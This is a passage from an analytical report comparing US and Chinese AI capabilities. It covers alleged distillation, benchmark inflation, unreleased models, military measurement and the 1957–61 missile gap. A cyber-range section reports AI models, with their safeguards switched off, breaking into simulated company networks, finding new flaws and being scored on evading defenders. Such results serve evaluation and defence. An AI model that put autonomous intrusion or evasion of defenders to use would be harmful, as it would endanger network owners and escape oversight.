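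The assessment does not contradict Britain's earlier finding that open-weight models were catching up in cybersecurity, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026).

### Does copying flatter the scores?

American officials say Chinese models do better on some tests than on others because their developers copied American models. The most detailed version of this charge is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published on 8 September. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of collecting billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since at least late 2024. They alleged that the companies used resellers to get around regional bans, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and that distillation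 was the core of the companies' strategy. According to Just Security, Anthropic had said in February that three of the companies used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusation was baseless. In the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and argued that American companies' own reports show them distilling Chinese models. It also accused Washington of using its security agencies to protect private companies. An earlier reply, in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* (2026), pointed to the very short time between the American and Chinese releases. The translators noted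 that the ministry both denied the copying and defended it as normal. These positions are compatible, but they leave open how much copying took place.

The ministry's point about timing has some force. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which seems too short to train such a large model from scratch but may be enough for the last stages of training. The agencies' account of DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out, so it could at most have helped with later versions. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times objected in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had given no evidence. The accusation may well be right in substance,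 especially since American companies had reported similar activity, but outsiders can't yet judge how much of China's progress distillation explains.

If the copying did happen, it could raise scores on familiar tests more than ability on new tasks. Distillation should improve a model most on the kinds of questions that its developer put to the stronger model. Developers know which benchmarks their customers look at, so they have a reason to ask questions like the ones on those benchmarks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in an April 2026 memo that distilled models could seem comparable on selected benchmarks, ASIS International reported.

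The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* applied this idea to hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a developer who copied Claude's answers would get few about hacking. This would explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests and badly on ExploitBench.

This is still a hypothesis, because the joint assessment did not test it and the other evidence is mixed. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, supports it. In December 2025 CAISI reported that the model was within a point of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, but scored 40% to GPT-5's 74% on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. GLM-5.2 is evidence against it, because the agencies accuse Zhipu of distilling American models too, yet GLM-5.2 was about six months behind the American frontier overall and only about four months behind in cybersecurity. A simpler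 explanation for Kimi K3's results is that Moonshot put less effort into hacking than into coding. A proper test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with outputs from American models and one without, and compare them on familiar and new tasks.

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, drew the stronger conclusion that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us", according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). This would follow only if Chinese developers did nothing but copy. Even if Moonshot did copy Claude Fable 5, Arena's voters preferred Moonshot's Kimi K3 for front-end coding.

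### Models that laboratories keep back

Most comparisons between countries cover only models that the public can use. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01. The company launched it for a restricted group in April and released Claude Fable 5, a model of about the same capability, in June. A public ranking from May would therefore have missed a level of capability that Anthropic had reached about three months earlier.

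Such a ranking misses more for some skills than for others. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench, while GPT-5.5, the best publicly available model in the comparison, scored 41%. But Mythos Preview was only two points ahead of GPT-5.5 on PortBench and five points behind it on CTF-Archive-Diamond.

Unreleased models can make the public lag too short or too long. Suppose that the public lag is L months, that American laboratories release their models a months after finishing them, and that Chinese laboratories wait b months. If these delays and the lag are steady, the lag between what the laboratories actually have is

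L + a − b

If the public lag is five months, and American developers delay release by three months and Chinese developers by one, the real lag is seven months. If the two delays are swapped, the real lag is three months. If both sides delay equally, the public lag is correct even though neither side's best model is public.

The lag in months depends on when American laboratories first had a model as good as China's best, not on how good their newest secret model is. Adding Mythos Preview to a chart therefore does not change Kimi K3's lag, though it does widen the remaining gap in capability. According to scaling01's projection, Chinese models will match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch, with a margin of error from about nine to 14 months.

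Sacks argued that the American lead is even larger when unreleased models are counted, and he is probably right. scaling01 suggests that American companies were holding back their strongest models because of legal uncertainty over cyber and weapons risks, and that their more thorough safety testing may add about a month to the delay. Chinese developers have good commercial reasons to release quickly because they are trying to win users with open-weight models. But Sacks's claim also depends on how long Chinese developers wait before releasing their models, and there is much less public information about that.

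Even CAISI doesn't have the same access to Chinese models as to American ones. It tested the restricted Mythos Preview with some safeguards switched off, but for its report on GLM-5.2 it downloaded the Chinese models from a public website after their release. Chinese developers also publish little about their own testing, as a former State Department official complains in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. If a Chinese laboratory were withholding a much stronger model, public benchmarks would not reveal it. Intelligence agencies may know more, but outsiders can't check their estimates.

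### An American agency grading American models

CAISI's findings against Chinese models invite suspicion because its parent department has a stake in the contest. Lutnick added to that suspicion when the first DeepSeek report came out in 2025. He announced that DeepSeek "lags far behind", although Tom's Hardware (2025) noted that CAISI had not tested DeepSeek's newest model.

CAISI's defence is that it fixed its tests in advance. That rules out dropping the ones on which DeepSeek did well, but CAISI could still have chosen tests that were likely to favour American models. CAISI has also changed the suite between reports. The GLM-5.2 assessment in July left out ARC-AGI-2, which had shown one of the widest American leads in May, and added ExploitBench, on which Chinese models also do badly. These changes do not clearly favour either side.

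Who wrote a test does not seem to matter much either. Anthropic, an American company, worked with the researchers behind ExploitBench after finding earlier public tests too easy for Mythos Preview, and Kimi K3 did very badly on that test. But DeepSeek V4 Pro came within five points of GPT-5.5 on FrontierScience, even though OpenAI developed both the test and GPT-5.5.

Keeping PortBench secret stops developers from training on it, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether its tasks are fair or its scoring is accurate. Sceptics in Beijing therefore have the least reason to accept the tests that best reveal inflated scores.

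CAISI's cost comparison is easier to criticise because its rules are public. CAISI excluded every American model that did significantly worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. This comparison is useful to a customer choosing between two models of similar quality and price, but it does not show how much they would save by choosing DeepSeek V4 Pro over GPT-5.5. That saving is probably a large part of DeepSeek's appeal abroad.

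Political control over what CAISI publishes may threaten its credibility more than its choice of tests does. In an August 2026 letter, Khanna complained that the agency had lost two directors in four months, one of them after four days in the job. Khanna also cited press reports that CAISI had been blocked from publishing some assessments and had stopped publishing results on censorship in Chinese models. Khanna belongs to the opposition, but the claim about censorship results is consistent with CAISI's published reports. Its December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking included censorship scores, and its report on GLM-5.2 did not. The former official writing in Just Security recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results went unpublished for months because the department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. If officials can delay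 or block reports, the published ones may give a skewed picture even when every score in them is accurate.

Some evidence also supports CAISI. It has published results that do not favour the United States, including near-equal scores in mathematics and the cases in which OpenAI's models looked up answers. Epoch AI, which has no such tie to the government, also placed DeepSeek V4 Pro close to GPT-5. The former official recommends regular joint assessments with allies, which Beijing would find harder to dismiss as protectionism. The Kimi K3 assessment shows that two governments can complete a joint assessment within a week, though China may not regard a close American ally as a neutral examiner.

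## How could military advantage in AI be measured?

Suppose CAISI is right that the best American models are several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The American armed forces gain nothing from that lead until they have bought a model, connected it to their data, tested it and taught people when to rely on it. China's forces have to do the same work, and the side that does it faster may end up with the better system even if its model is weaker.

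### From a model to a weapon

One example is finding enemy warships in satellite images, a task that interests China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and found many for technology to detect American ships and submarines.

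The best chatbot is probably unsuited to detecting ships, which requires a model that interprets images, often from radar. The PLA's requests cover computer vision and software for merging sensor data as well as language models. A country can therefore lead on every language model benchmark and still lack a good ship detector.

The developer also needs labelled images of the right ships, by day and night, in good weather and bad. An army can collect these in peacetime, but in a war the enemy will switch off radio beacons, change course and cover up whatever makes a ship recognisable, so the images the model has to interpret may look quite different from those it was trained on.

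Even an accurate test result can mislead. Suppose a model spots 95% of warships and mistakes only 1% of other vessels for warships. In a stretch of sea with 20 warships and 10,000 other vessels, it will flag 19 warships and about 100 freighters and fishing boats, so only about one alert in six will be real.

How officers use those alerts depends on doctrine and training. Doctrine determines who may act on an alert and what confirmation they need. Officers who trust every alert will waste missiles and may sink a ferry. Checking each one by hand sacrifices much of the speed the software was supposed to provide. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA sees AI decision aids partly as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. This could backfire, because inexperienced officers may also be slower to notice when the software is wrong.

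An army with poor networks gains little from a better model, because an alert is useful only if it reaches a weapon before the ship has moved. Suppose half of alerts arrive in time. A model that finds 90% of the warships then gives the commander usable positions for 45% of them, and a model that finds 99% raises this to just under 50%. Keeping the old model but improving communications so that 70% of alerts arrive in time would give 63%.

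The enemy will also try to make the system fail by using decoys, jamming or attacks on the satellites. Probasco and colleagues recommend that the United States invest in deception and in ways of hiding from Chinese sensors. If it succeeds, Chinese trials will be poor evidence of how well a Chinese system would work against the American navy.

### Net assessment

A weapon's value depends on how the opponent responds to it, so the Pentagon has long had analysts who make net assessments rather than counting weapons. Andrew Marshall, a strategist from the RAND Corporation, set up the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment in 1973 and ran it until 2015. In March 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office disbanded and asked for a plan to rebuild it. Four months later, the White House requested regular AI net assessments in its AI Action Plan.

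To assess ship detection, a net assessor would start from a particular conflict, such as a blockade of Taiwan, and ask how many American ships the PLA could find and hit in the first week, rather than count the systems China has bought. The assessor would also ask how far American decoys would reduce that number, and whether the trend favours the side searching or the side hiding. Marshall's office also studied how the rival itself saw the balance, since a government decides whether to attack based on its own estimate, even if that estimate is wrong.

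Some of these ideas are older than the office. In January 1959 Albert Wohlstetter, another RAND strategist, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that deterrence depended on the force the United States would have left after being hit first, not on how many missiles each side had. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap*, published early in John F. Kennedy's presidency, similarly called counting missiles to measure a gap "a meaningless drill in arithmetic".

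Net assessments are harder to check than counts because they rest on more assumptions and governments keep most of the assessments secret. They also need counts as inputs. Wohlstetter asked a good question but answered it using estimates of the Soviet missile force that turned out to be far too high.

### What outsiders can observe

Procurement notices are the most detailed public evidence on Chinese military AI. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 contracts with a listed price totaled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. That total is a small fraction of the several hundred billion dollars China spends on its military each year.

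Of the 15 suppliers with the most contracts, 11 were state-owned companies or research institutes with ties to the defence sector. But among all 338 suppliers with at least two contracts, McFaul and colleagues found that almost three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. Two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010, and the vast majority were not under American sanctions. Sanctions aimed at China's traditional arms makers would therefore miss much of the PLA's AI supply. Many of the newer companies probably have informal ties to the state, so the three-quarters figure is not a reliable measure of how private the sector is.

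The number of contracts is rising moderately. The PLA published 1,249 award notices from May to December 2024, compared with 1,039 in the same months of 2023. McFaul and colleagues call this a 16% increase, but their counts give 20%. The total value rose by 12.5%. An earlier CSET study found 343 AI-related contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020, but it also covered purchases by state-owned defence companies, so its count can't be used to extend the trend back to 2020.

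The requests for proposals show what the PLA wants to buy. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign of experimentation and rapid prototyping. Some requests were still ambitious, including one for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

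A request is evidence of an army's ambitions, but it may equally reflect what the army lacks. Dividing 2,857 awards by 9,000 requests would not give a success rate, because researchers collected the two sets separately and the awards data has a gap in early 2023. Neither set includes classified contracts, which presumably cover the most sensitive systems. Outsiders also cannot easily check the findings on requests, because the documents are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually.

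CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics. These writers saw AI as a unique opportunity to catch up with or overtake the United States militarily, but they openly described several obstacles to developing and deploying it. Some of those obstacles may have shrunk, since the articles are older than today's language models. The articles still give reason to doubt that a centralised state can put new technology into its army at will.

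These studies show that the PLA is buying AI widely and in small amounts, but they do not show whether it is ahead of or behind the American armed forces, because none of them counts American contracts by the same rules.

A second indicator is the **time between a model's release and its use by soldiers**. Slower adoption can cancel a country's lead in capability. Suppose the best Chinese model is six months behind the best American one, American units receive a new model a year after its release, and Chinese units receive theirs after six months. Both armies then use equally capable models.

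Public figures on this delay are scarce. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy sets a target of 30 days from public release, and the PLA's requests often ask for delivery within three to six months, but both are statements of intent. A measurement would record when ordinary units first used a given model for real work. It would also have to separate office work from combat, since an army can use a chatbot for clerical tasks long before it trusts one to choose targets.

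**Exercises and wargames.** Exercises come closer to showing whether AI makes a force more effective. Emelia Probasco reported in a 2024 CSET study that an American army corps using the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data to help find targets, did with about 20 people what had taken about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This measures military output, which no model benchmark does. But the corps did not face an enemy using all the means of a major power to deceive Maven.

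Simulations can leave out conditions that matter in combat. In 2020 an AI pilot beat an experienced American fighter pilot 5–0 in a simulated dogfight organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The AI received its opponent's exact position throughout, which no real aircraft would. Wargame designers must decide in advance how well each side's AI works, and that decision may determine the winner. China publishes little about its own exercises, so there are rarely Chinese results to compare with American ones.

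**Cyber tests.** Hacking is the military skill that outsiders can test most directly, because a simulated network is much closer to a real one than a simulated dogfight is to a real fight. Britain's AI Security Institute runs simulated networks called cyber ranges. It and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on the smaller range, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete that range. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten for the earlier version, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

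*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the institute on 1 December 2026, reports results from its hardest range, a hardened company network with no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. The two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run and found new security flaws. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded.

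The models had some advantages that a real attacker might lack. The institute had switched off their safeguards, and a set-up error gave them more initial access than intended. Most importantly, nobody was defending the network. A security team that notices an intruder can close accounts and disconnect machines, so an attacker also needs to stay hidden. If an attack takes 32 steps and each step carries a 5% risk of detection, the attacker would finish unnoticed only about 19% of the time (0.95 to the power of 32), even if the attack always works on an undefended network.

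Some evidence suggests that AI models are worse at hiding from defenders than at attacking. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. On evasion it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model. A test without defenders therefore measures the skills that recently improved most, but not evasion, which barely improved.

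Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with the British institute's result. This apparent conflict matters because OpenAI defines its "Critical" level of cyber risk partly by attacks on hardened systems, and the institute said its test supported that rating for both models. The most likely explanation is that the two testers mean different things by "hardened", which has no agreed technical threshold.

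The test also doesn't compare countries, because both models were American. The closest Chinese result is from Kimi K3, which succeeded in one of ten attempts on the smaller network. A net assessment of cyber power would need to measure how each country's attackers perform against the other's defenders, with both sides using AI. American models might then matter at least as much for finding and repairing flaws in American networks as for attacking Chinese ones.

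### The missile gap of 1957 to 1961

The best-documented case of a government misjudging a rival's military technology is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s, many American officials and politicians believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. But the United States never had fewer ICBMs in place than the Soviet Union during those years, as the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* explains.

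The missile gap scare began in 1957, when the Soviet Union announced in August that it had successfully tested an ICBM and in October launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). By February 1960 they had lowered the forecast for mid-1961 to between 140 and 200 launchers. The true number was four, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written inside the CIA.

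The forecasts for mid-1963 show how slowly the agencies corrected themselves and how widely they disagreed:

| Date of estimate | Main estimate | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 | 200 |
| August 1960 | 400 | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | 250 | no dissent |
| Actual number, mid-1963 | 91 | | |

Some of these figures are for missiles and others for launchers, but the difference is small compared with the errors.

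The estimates were wrong because the agencies knew a good deal about the Soviet missile but almost nothing about how many the Soviet Union was deploying. They could work out the missile's range and size by monitoring test flights with radar, but this didn't show how many missiles had been deployed. In April 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations and confirmed only one, the test range. CIA analysts had learned from American contractors that a force of 500 missiles might need up to half a million construction workers, and they could find no sign of such an effort. But the U-2 spy plane had photographed only part of the country, so they could not rule out missiles elsewhere.

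The estimators' biggest mistake was to infer deployment from testing. Because the Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, they assumed it would build the missile in large numbers. The SS-6 was powerful and reliable, but it was huge, needed elaborate launch facilities and used a fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. Around 1958, Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor. The estimators had evidence that the rocket worked well, but none about whether it was a practical weapon. A government that infers China's military strength from the benchmark scores of Chinese AI models would risk a similar mistake.

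The agencies disagreed because, with so little evidence, each relied on its own assumptions. Air Force intelligence believed that Moscow wanted decisive superiority over the United States, while most of the others thought it would settle for a smaller force. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, traces the figure of 500 missiles to an earlier forecast of 500 Soviet bombers. By Kaplan's account, when the bombers did not appear, the Air Force applied the same number to missiles. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but different assumptions, and their estimates of Soviet ICBMs were more accurate, although they did worse on medium-range missiles.

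The military services also had a financial interest in the estimates. A large Soviet missile force would justify a large American one, which the Air Force would own. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for funds, so they had reason to prefer low estimates. Kaplan writes that few people in the CIA or the Air Force took the low figures seriously, partly because the motive was so obvious. Yet the Army and Navy were the closest to the truth. An agency's interests are a good reason to examine its estimate carefully, but they do not show whether it is wrong.

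In February 1961, Sherman Kent, who headed the board that produced the estimates, drafted an unusually frank briefing note. He wrote that the evidence on deployment was so fragmentary that analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, but that the threat was too important for them to refuse.

In 1958 Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat who hoped to become president, told the CIA that it was undercounting Soviet missile tests. His source was Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM. An official inquiry found nothing to support the claim. Lanphier's contacts had probably included tests of shorter-range missiles in their count.

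The Eisenhower administration added to the confusion when it corrected its method for estimating Soviet missile numbers. In 1959 the defense secretary, Neil McElroy, had testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no gap, because the estimates now described what the Soviet Union would probably do rather than what it could do. The new method was better, but the change looked like a trick. Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing that month by demanding to know why the method had changed.

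President Eisenhower was less worried. An aide had shown him how the earlier scare about bombers rested on false assumptions, and the U-2 flights had found no missile sites, but he could not mention the flights without revealing a secret programme. Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of the 1960 campaign, and said that October that the Soviet Union would be "ahead of us in those very decisive weapons of war". Day argues in *Of myths and missiles* that Kennedy knew about the intelligence data by July 1960 at the latest, but could still legitimately side with the Air Force while the matter was unsettled.

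The first successful Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights combined. Over the following year, analysts went through the suspected missile sites and found that many had no missiles. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, had meanwhile reported that the Soviet ICBM force was practically non-existent.

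The new estimate of 21 September 1961 put the Soviet long-range missile force at 10 to 25 launchers, which was still too high. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which reprints the estimate, shows that analysts had good coverage of only a little more than half of the likely areas. It also shows that they had been right about the Soviet Union's 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Western Europe. Moscow had put its effort into these missiles, which threatened America's allies, while the Americans concentrated on those that could reach the United States.

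The Air Force still maintained that the Soviet Union had about 50 ICBM launchers. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) lists, as one of its reasons, that the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial missile force. This reasoning was nearly circular, because the Air Force had long cited Soviet aims as a reason to expect many missiles.

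Bird and Bird report that Sputnik and the Soviet ICBM test led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. In early 1961, before the inflated estimates of Soviet missile numbers were corrected, Kennedy accelerated the Minuteman missile and Polaris submarine programmes. The estimates very probably made these decisions easier to take and to defend.

But the build-up continued after the gap disappeared. According to an account on Weapons and Warfare, White House adviser Carl Kaysen asked whether the planned number of American missiles rested on an exaggerated estimate, but this had little effect. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Another Weapons and Warfare article reports that Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, explained the decision in 1967. He said the Soviet Union had few missiles in 1961 but had the industry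 to build many, and the United States could not be sure of Soviet intentions, so it insured itself against a Soviet build-up.

McNamara had an obvious interest in this explanation, but the September 1961 estimate gives it some support. According to the estimate, the Soviet Union could feasibly add 100 or even 150 launchers a year from about 1963. The Soviet Union did eventually build more ICBMs than the United States, though the American build-up may have been partly why. The missile gap therefore seems to have brought the American programme forward and won it more support, while fear of what Moscow might do next and pressure from the Air Force and Congress kept it going.

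### Would an AI gap last longer?

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a paper mainly about losing control of advanced AI, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". They worry that two rivals could misjudge the military balance and go to war, each expecting to win. If AI is as hard to count as they say, a mistaken belief in an AI gap could last longer than the four years it took to disprove the missile gap.

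Missiles were also hard to count before there were satellites. AI is easier to measure in one respect, because anyone can download Kimi K3 and test it, whereas no American had ever seen a Soviet ICBM in the late 1950s. A serious error about publicly released Chinese models should therefore last for months at most.

Errors about military use of AI could go uncorrected for much longer. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but not the software inside it or the judgement of the officers who use it. Procurement notices give some indication of military use, but the PLA can stop publishing them at any time. Analysts have roughly the kind of evidence the CIA had in 1959, with good information about the technology and little about its deployment.

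Assessments of military AI may also go out of date within months, even if they are correct when made. In 1961 American analysts thought that a new Soviet missile site would take at least 18 months to become operational, so a photograph of an empty field was good evidence for more than a year. An army that already has suitable computers and trained staff can replace one AI model with a better one much more quickly.

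The missile gap illustrates only one kind of error, which is overestimating an adversary. Khrushchev encouraged American fears by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and most of the pressure within the United States was towards high estimates too. But intelligence services can also underestimate an adversary. Kaplan describes a head of American naval intelligence who refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had built an atomic bomb. Someone who remembers only the missile gap might dismiss good evidence that the PLA is using AI well.

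Governments could avoid some of the mistakes of 1957 to 1961 by asking analysts for separate estimates of what China could deploy and what it probably will. RAND's strategists thought they were being cautious by testing their conclusions against a Soviet force of 150 missiles instead of 500, but nobody had told them that some agencies expected only 50. An AI net assessment should therefore include every agency's lowest and highest estimates, and each agency should state in advance what evidence would lead it to revise them.

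## How could economic advantage from AI be measured?

An economy, like an army, gains little from a technology until people use it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, developed the best-known theory of great-power competition based on this idea. In *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024), he distinguishes a state's capacity to produce breakthroughs first from its capacity to spread them across its economy. He thinks most assessments of technological leadership give too little weight to how well states spread breakthroughs.

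### The case for diffusion

Ding's theory is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other inventions more valuable. A country that dominates one new industry gains little overall, because even a large industry is a small part of the economy. A general-purpose technology can raise productivity in almost every industry, but only after each one has found uses for it, reorganised its work and hired people who can adapt it. These changes take decades, and Ding argues that the country that trains ordinary engineers most widely makes them fastest.

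A slightly worse technology can bring a larger gain if it is used in more of the economy. Suppose one country's AI cuts costs by 10% in activities that make up 20% of its economy. The total saving is 2%. If a rival's AI cuts costs by only 8% but is used in 40% of its economy, the rival saves 3.2%.

Ding's 2024 book tests the theory on three industrial revolutions. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, review these cases:

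- **Britain in the first industrial revolution.** Britain had many mechanics and engineers, some trained at evening lectures in mechanics' institutes, and they spread machinery across many trades.
- **The United States in the second.** Germany led in chemistry, but American companies adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts more widely, and the United States overtook Britain in productivity.
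- **The United States and Japan in the third.** Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread further through the American economy, especially its services.

The book also compares a wider group of countries and links training in software engineering to the spread of computers.

Ding (2023) limits the claim to long-run economic growth. In Senate testimony that year, Ding said it had less bearing on how AI might affect national security. The theory is therefore not a reason to ignore a Chinese lead in, say, automated hacking.

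Ding is sceptical about China. In an essay in China Leadership Monitor, Ding describes an "AI implementation gap", citing China's limited adoption of earlier digital technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled practitioners. An autumn 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, which the news site Minval Politika summarised in Russian, makes a similar case with more figures. American companies are more than twice as likely as Chinese ones to use cloud computing, and the American market for business software is about ten times the size of China's. In 2023 and 2024, 150 American universities had a researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 38 Chinese ones.

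Some of the article's evidence is old, including a 2022 ranking of cloud services and counts of research papers from 2015 to 2019. Weak adoption of one technology also doesn't guarantee weak adoption of the next. Many Chinese shoppers went straight from cash to paying by phone, without using credit cards. But AI often needs the older systems. When small Chinese hospitals tried to use DeepSeek's models, they found they had no software to collect the necessary data, and many rural hospitals still keep patient records on paper.

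### Objections to the theory

Daniel Drezner, of Tufts University, objects that nobody can reliably identify a general-purpose technology in advance, and that a theory about effects that take decades is little help to politicians. He also says the book has too little about politics. In reply, Ding gives one reason governments might neglect diffusion even if it matters most: its benefits are spread thinly over many companies, while support for a single industry creates a few large winners with a strong reason to lobby.

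David Kang, of the University of Southern California, argues more simply that Japan failed to overtake the United States because it had too few people. China has four times America's population, so it needs only a quarter of American income per head to match the American economy in size. Ding replies that Japan was a serious challenger, with 85% of American income per head and 71% of American output in the early 1990s, while China's output is now about 65% of America's. The two figures for Japan are inconsistent, because Ding puts Japan's population at about half of America's, and with 85% of the income per head its economy would have been only about 43% as large. The figures presumably rest on different ways of comparing prices. If the 43% figure is used, Kang's explanation looks stronger and the Japanese case is weaker evidence for diffusion.

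Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, of the University of California, Irvine, ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. If AI systems can do the engineering needed to adapt AI to each industry, a shortage of engineers matters less. That would help China in particular, since Ding counts this shortage among China's main weaknesses.

AI could also speed up AI research, which would favour the country with the best models. In the earlier calculation, suppose the leader's AI improves until it cuts costs by 20% while the rival's stays at 8%. The leader then saves 4% to the rival's 3.2%, even though its AI still reaches only half as much of the economy. But if the rival has equally good AI seven months later, its wider use of AI gives it the larger saving. Automated research therefore breaks Ding's pattern only if it makes the lag grow, or if the leader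 can use a brief advantage to gain something lasting. Historical cases can't settle whether either will happen, because earlier technologies such as electricity couldn't do research themselves.

### Productivity and spending

The theory's main prediction concerns productivity, which AI has barely affected so far. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) report a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the companies used AI, but over 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

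Researchers have measured large productivity gains from AI in particular jobs, but these can have little effect on national productivity. If AI makes its users 20% more productive in jobs that account for a tenth of the economy, and half the people in those jobs use it, national productivity rises by about 1%. Spread over several years, that rise would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Economists had the same trouble with computers, whose effects became visible in American productivity statistics only in the 1990s. Productivity is probably the best measure of economic advantage, but a government that waits for an advantage to appear in productivity statistics will learn of it many years late.

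Economic growth is easier to observe, but it can be misleading. When a company builds a data centre, the construction counts towards GDP that year, whether or not anyone later uses the building productively. But when an American company buys $1 billion of chips from Taiwan, statisticians add $1 billion to investment and subtract the same amount as imports, so the purchase itself adds nothing to American GDP.

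Jason Furman, a former White House economist, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money went on imports. The figure was about 0.6% when he included the effects of the stock market boom. Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

Other estimates make AI look much more important. According to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026), researchers at the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, expected investment by the big American cloud companies to add nearly 1.3 percentage points to American growth in 2026, and AI investment to add less than 0.4 points in China. Their American figure is probably higher than Furman's mostly because it does not fully subtract imports, though the two estimates also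 measure different things. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* puts American growth in the first half of 2025 at only 0.1% without spending on computers and software. Growth would still have been higher than that without AI, because imports would also have been lower and some of the money would have been spent elsewhere.

Private investment figures also exaggerate the American lead. In Stanford HAI's figures for 2025, which leave out Chinese state funds, American investment is 23 times China's. The Chinese researchers found a ratio of about eight to one for the capital spending of major technology companies in 2026. For all AI-related spending, including the cost of training and running models, they projected $840 billion for the United States and $220 billion for China, a ratio of less than four to one. They may want China to look stronger, but their broader definition is reasonable.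 None of these ratios measures what the money achieves, so a country that overpays for chips or builds too many data centres looks stronger on all of them.

### Who uses AI

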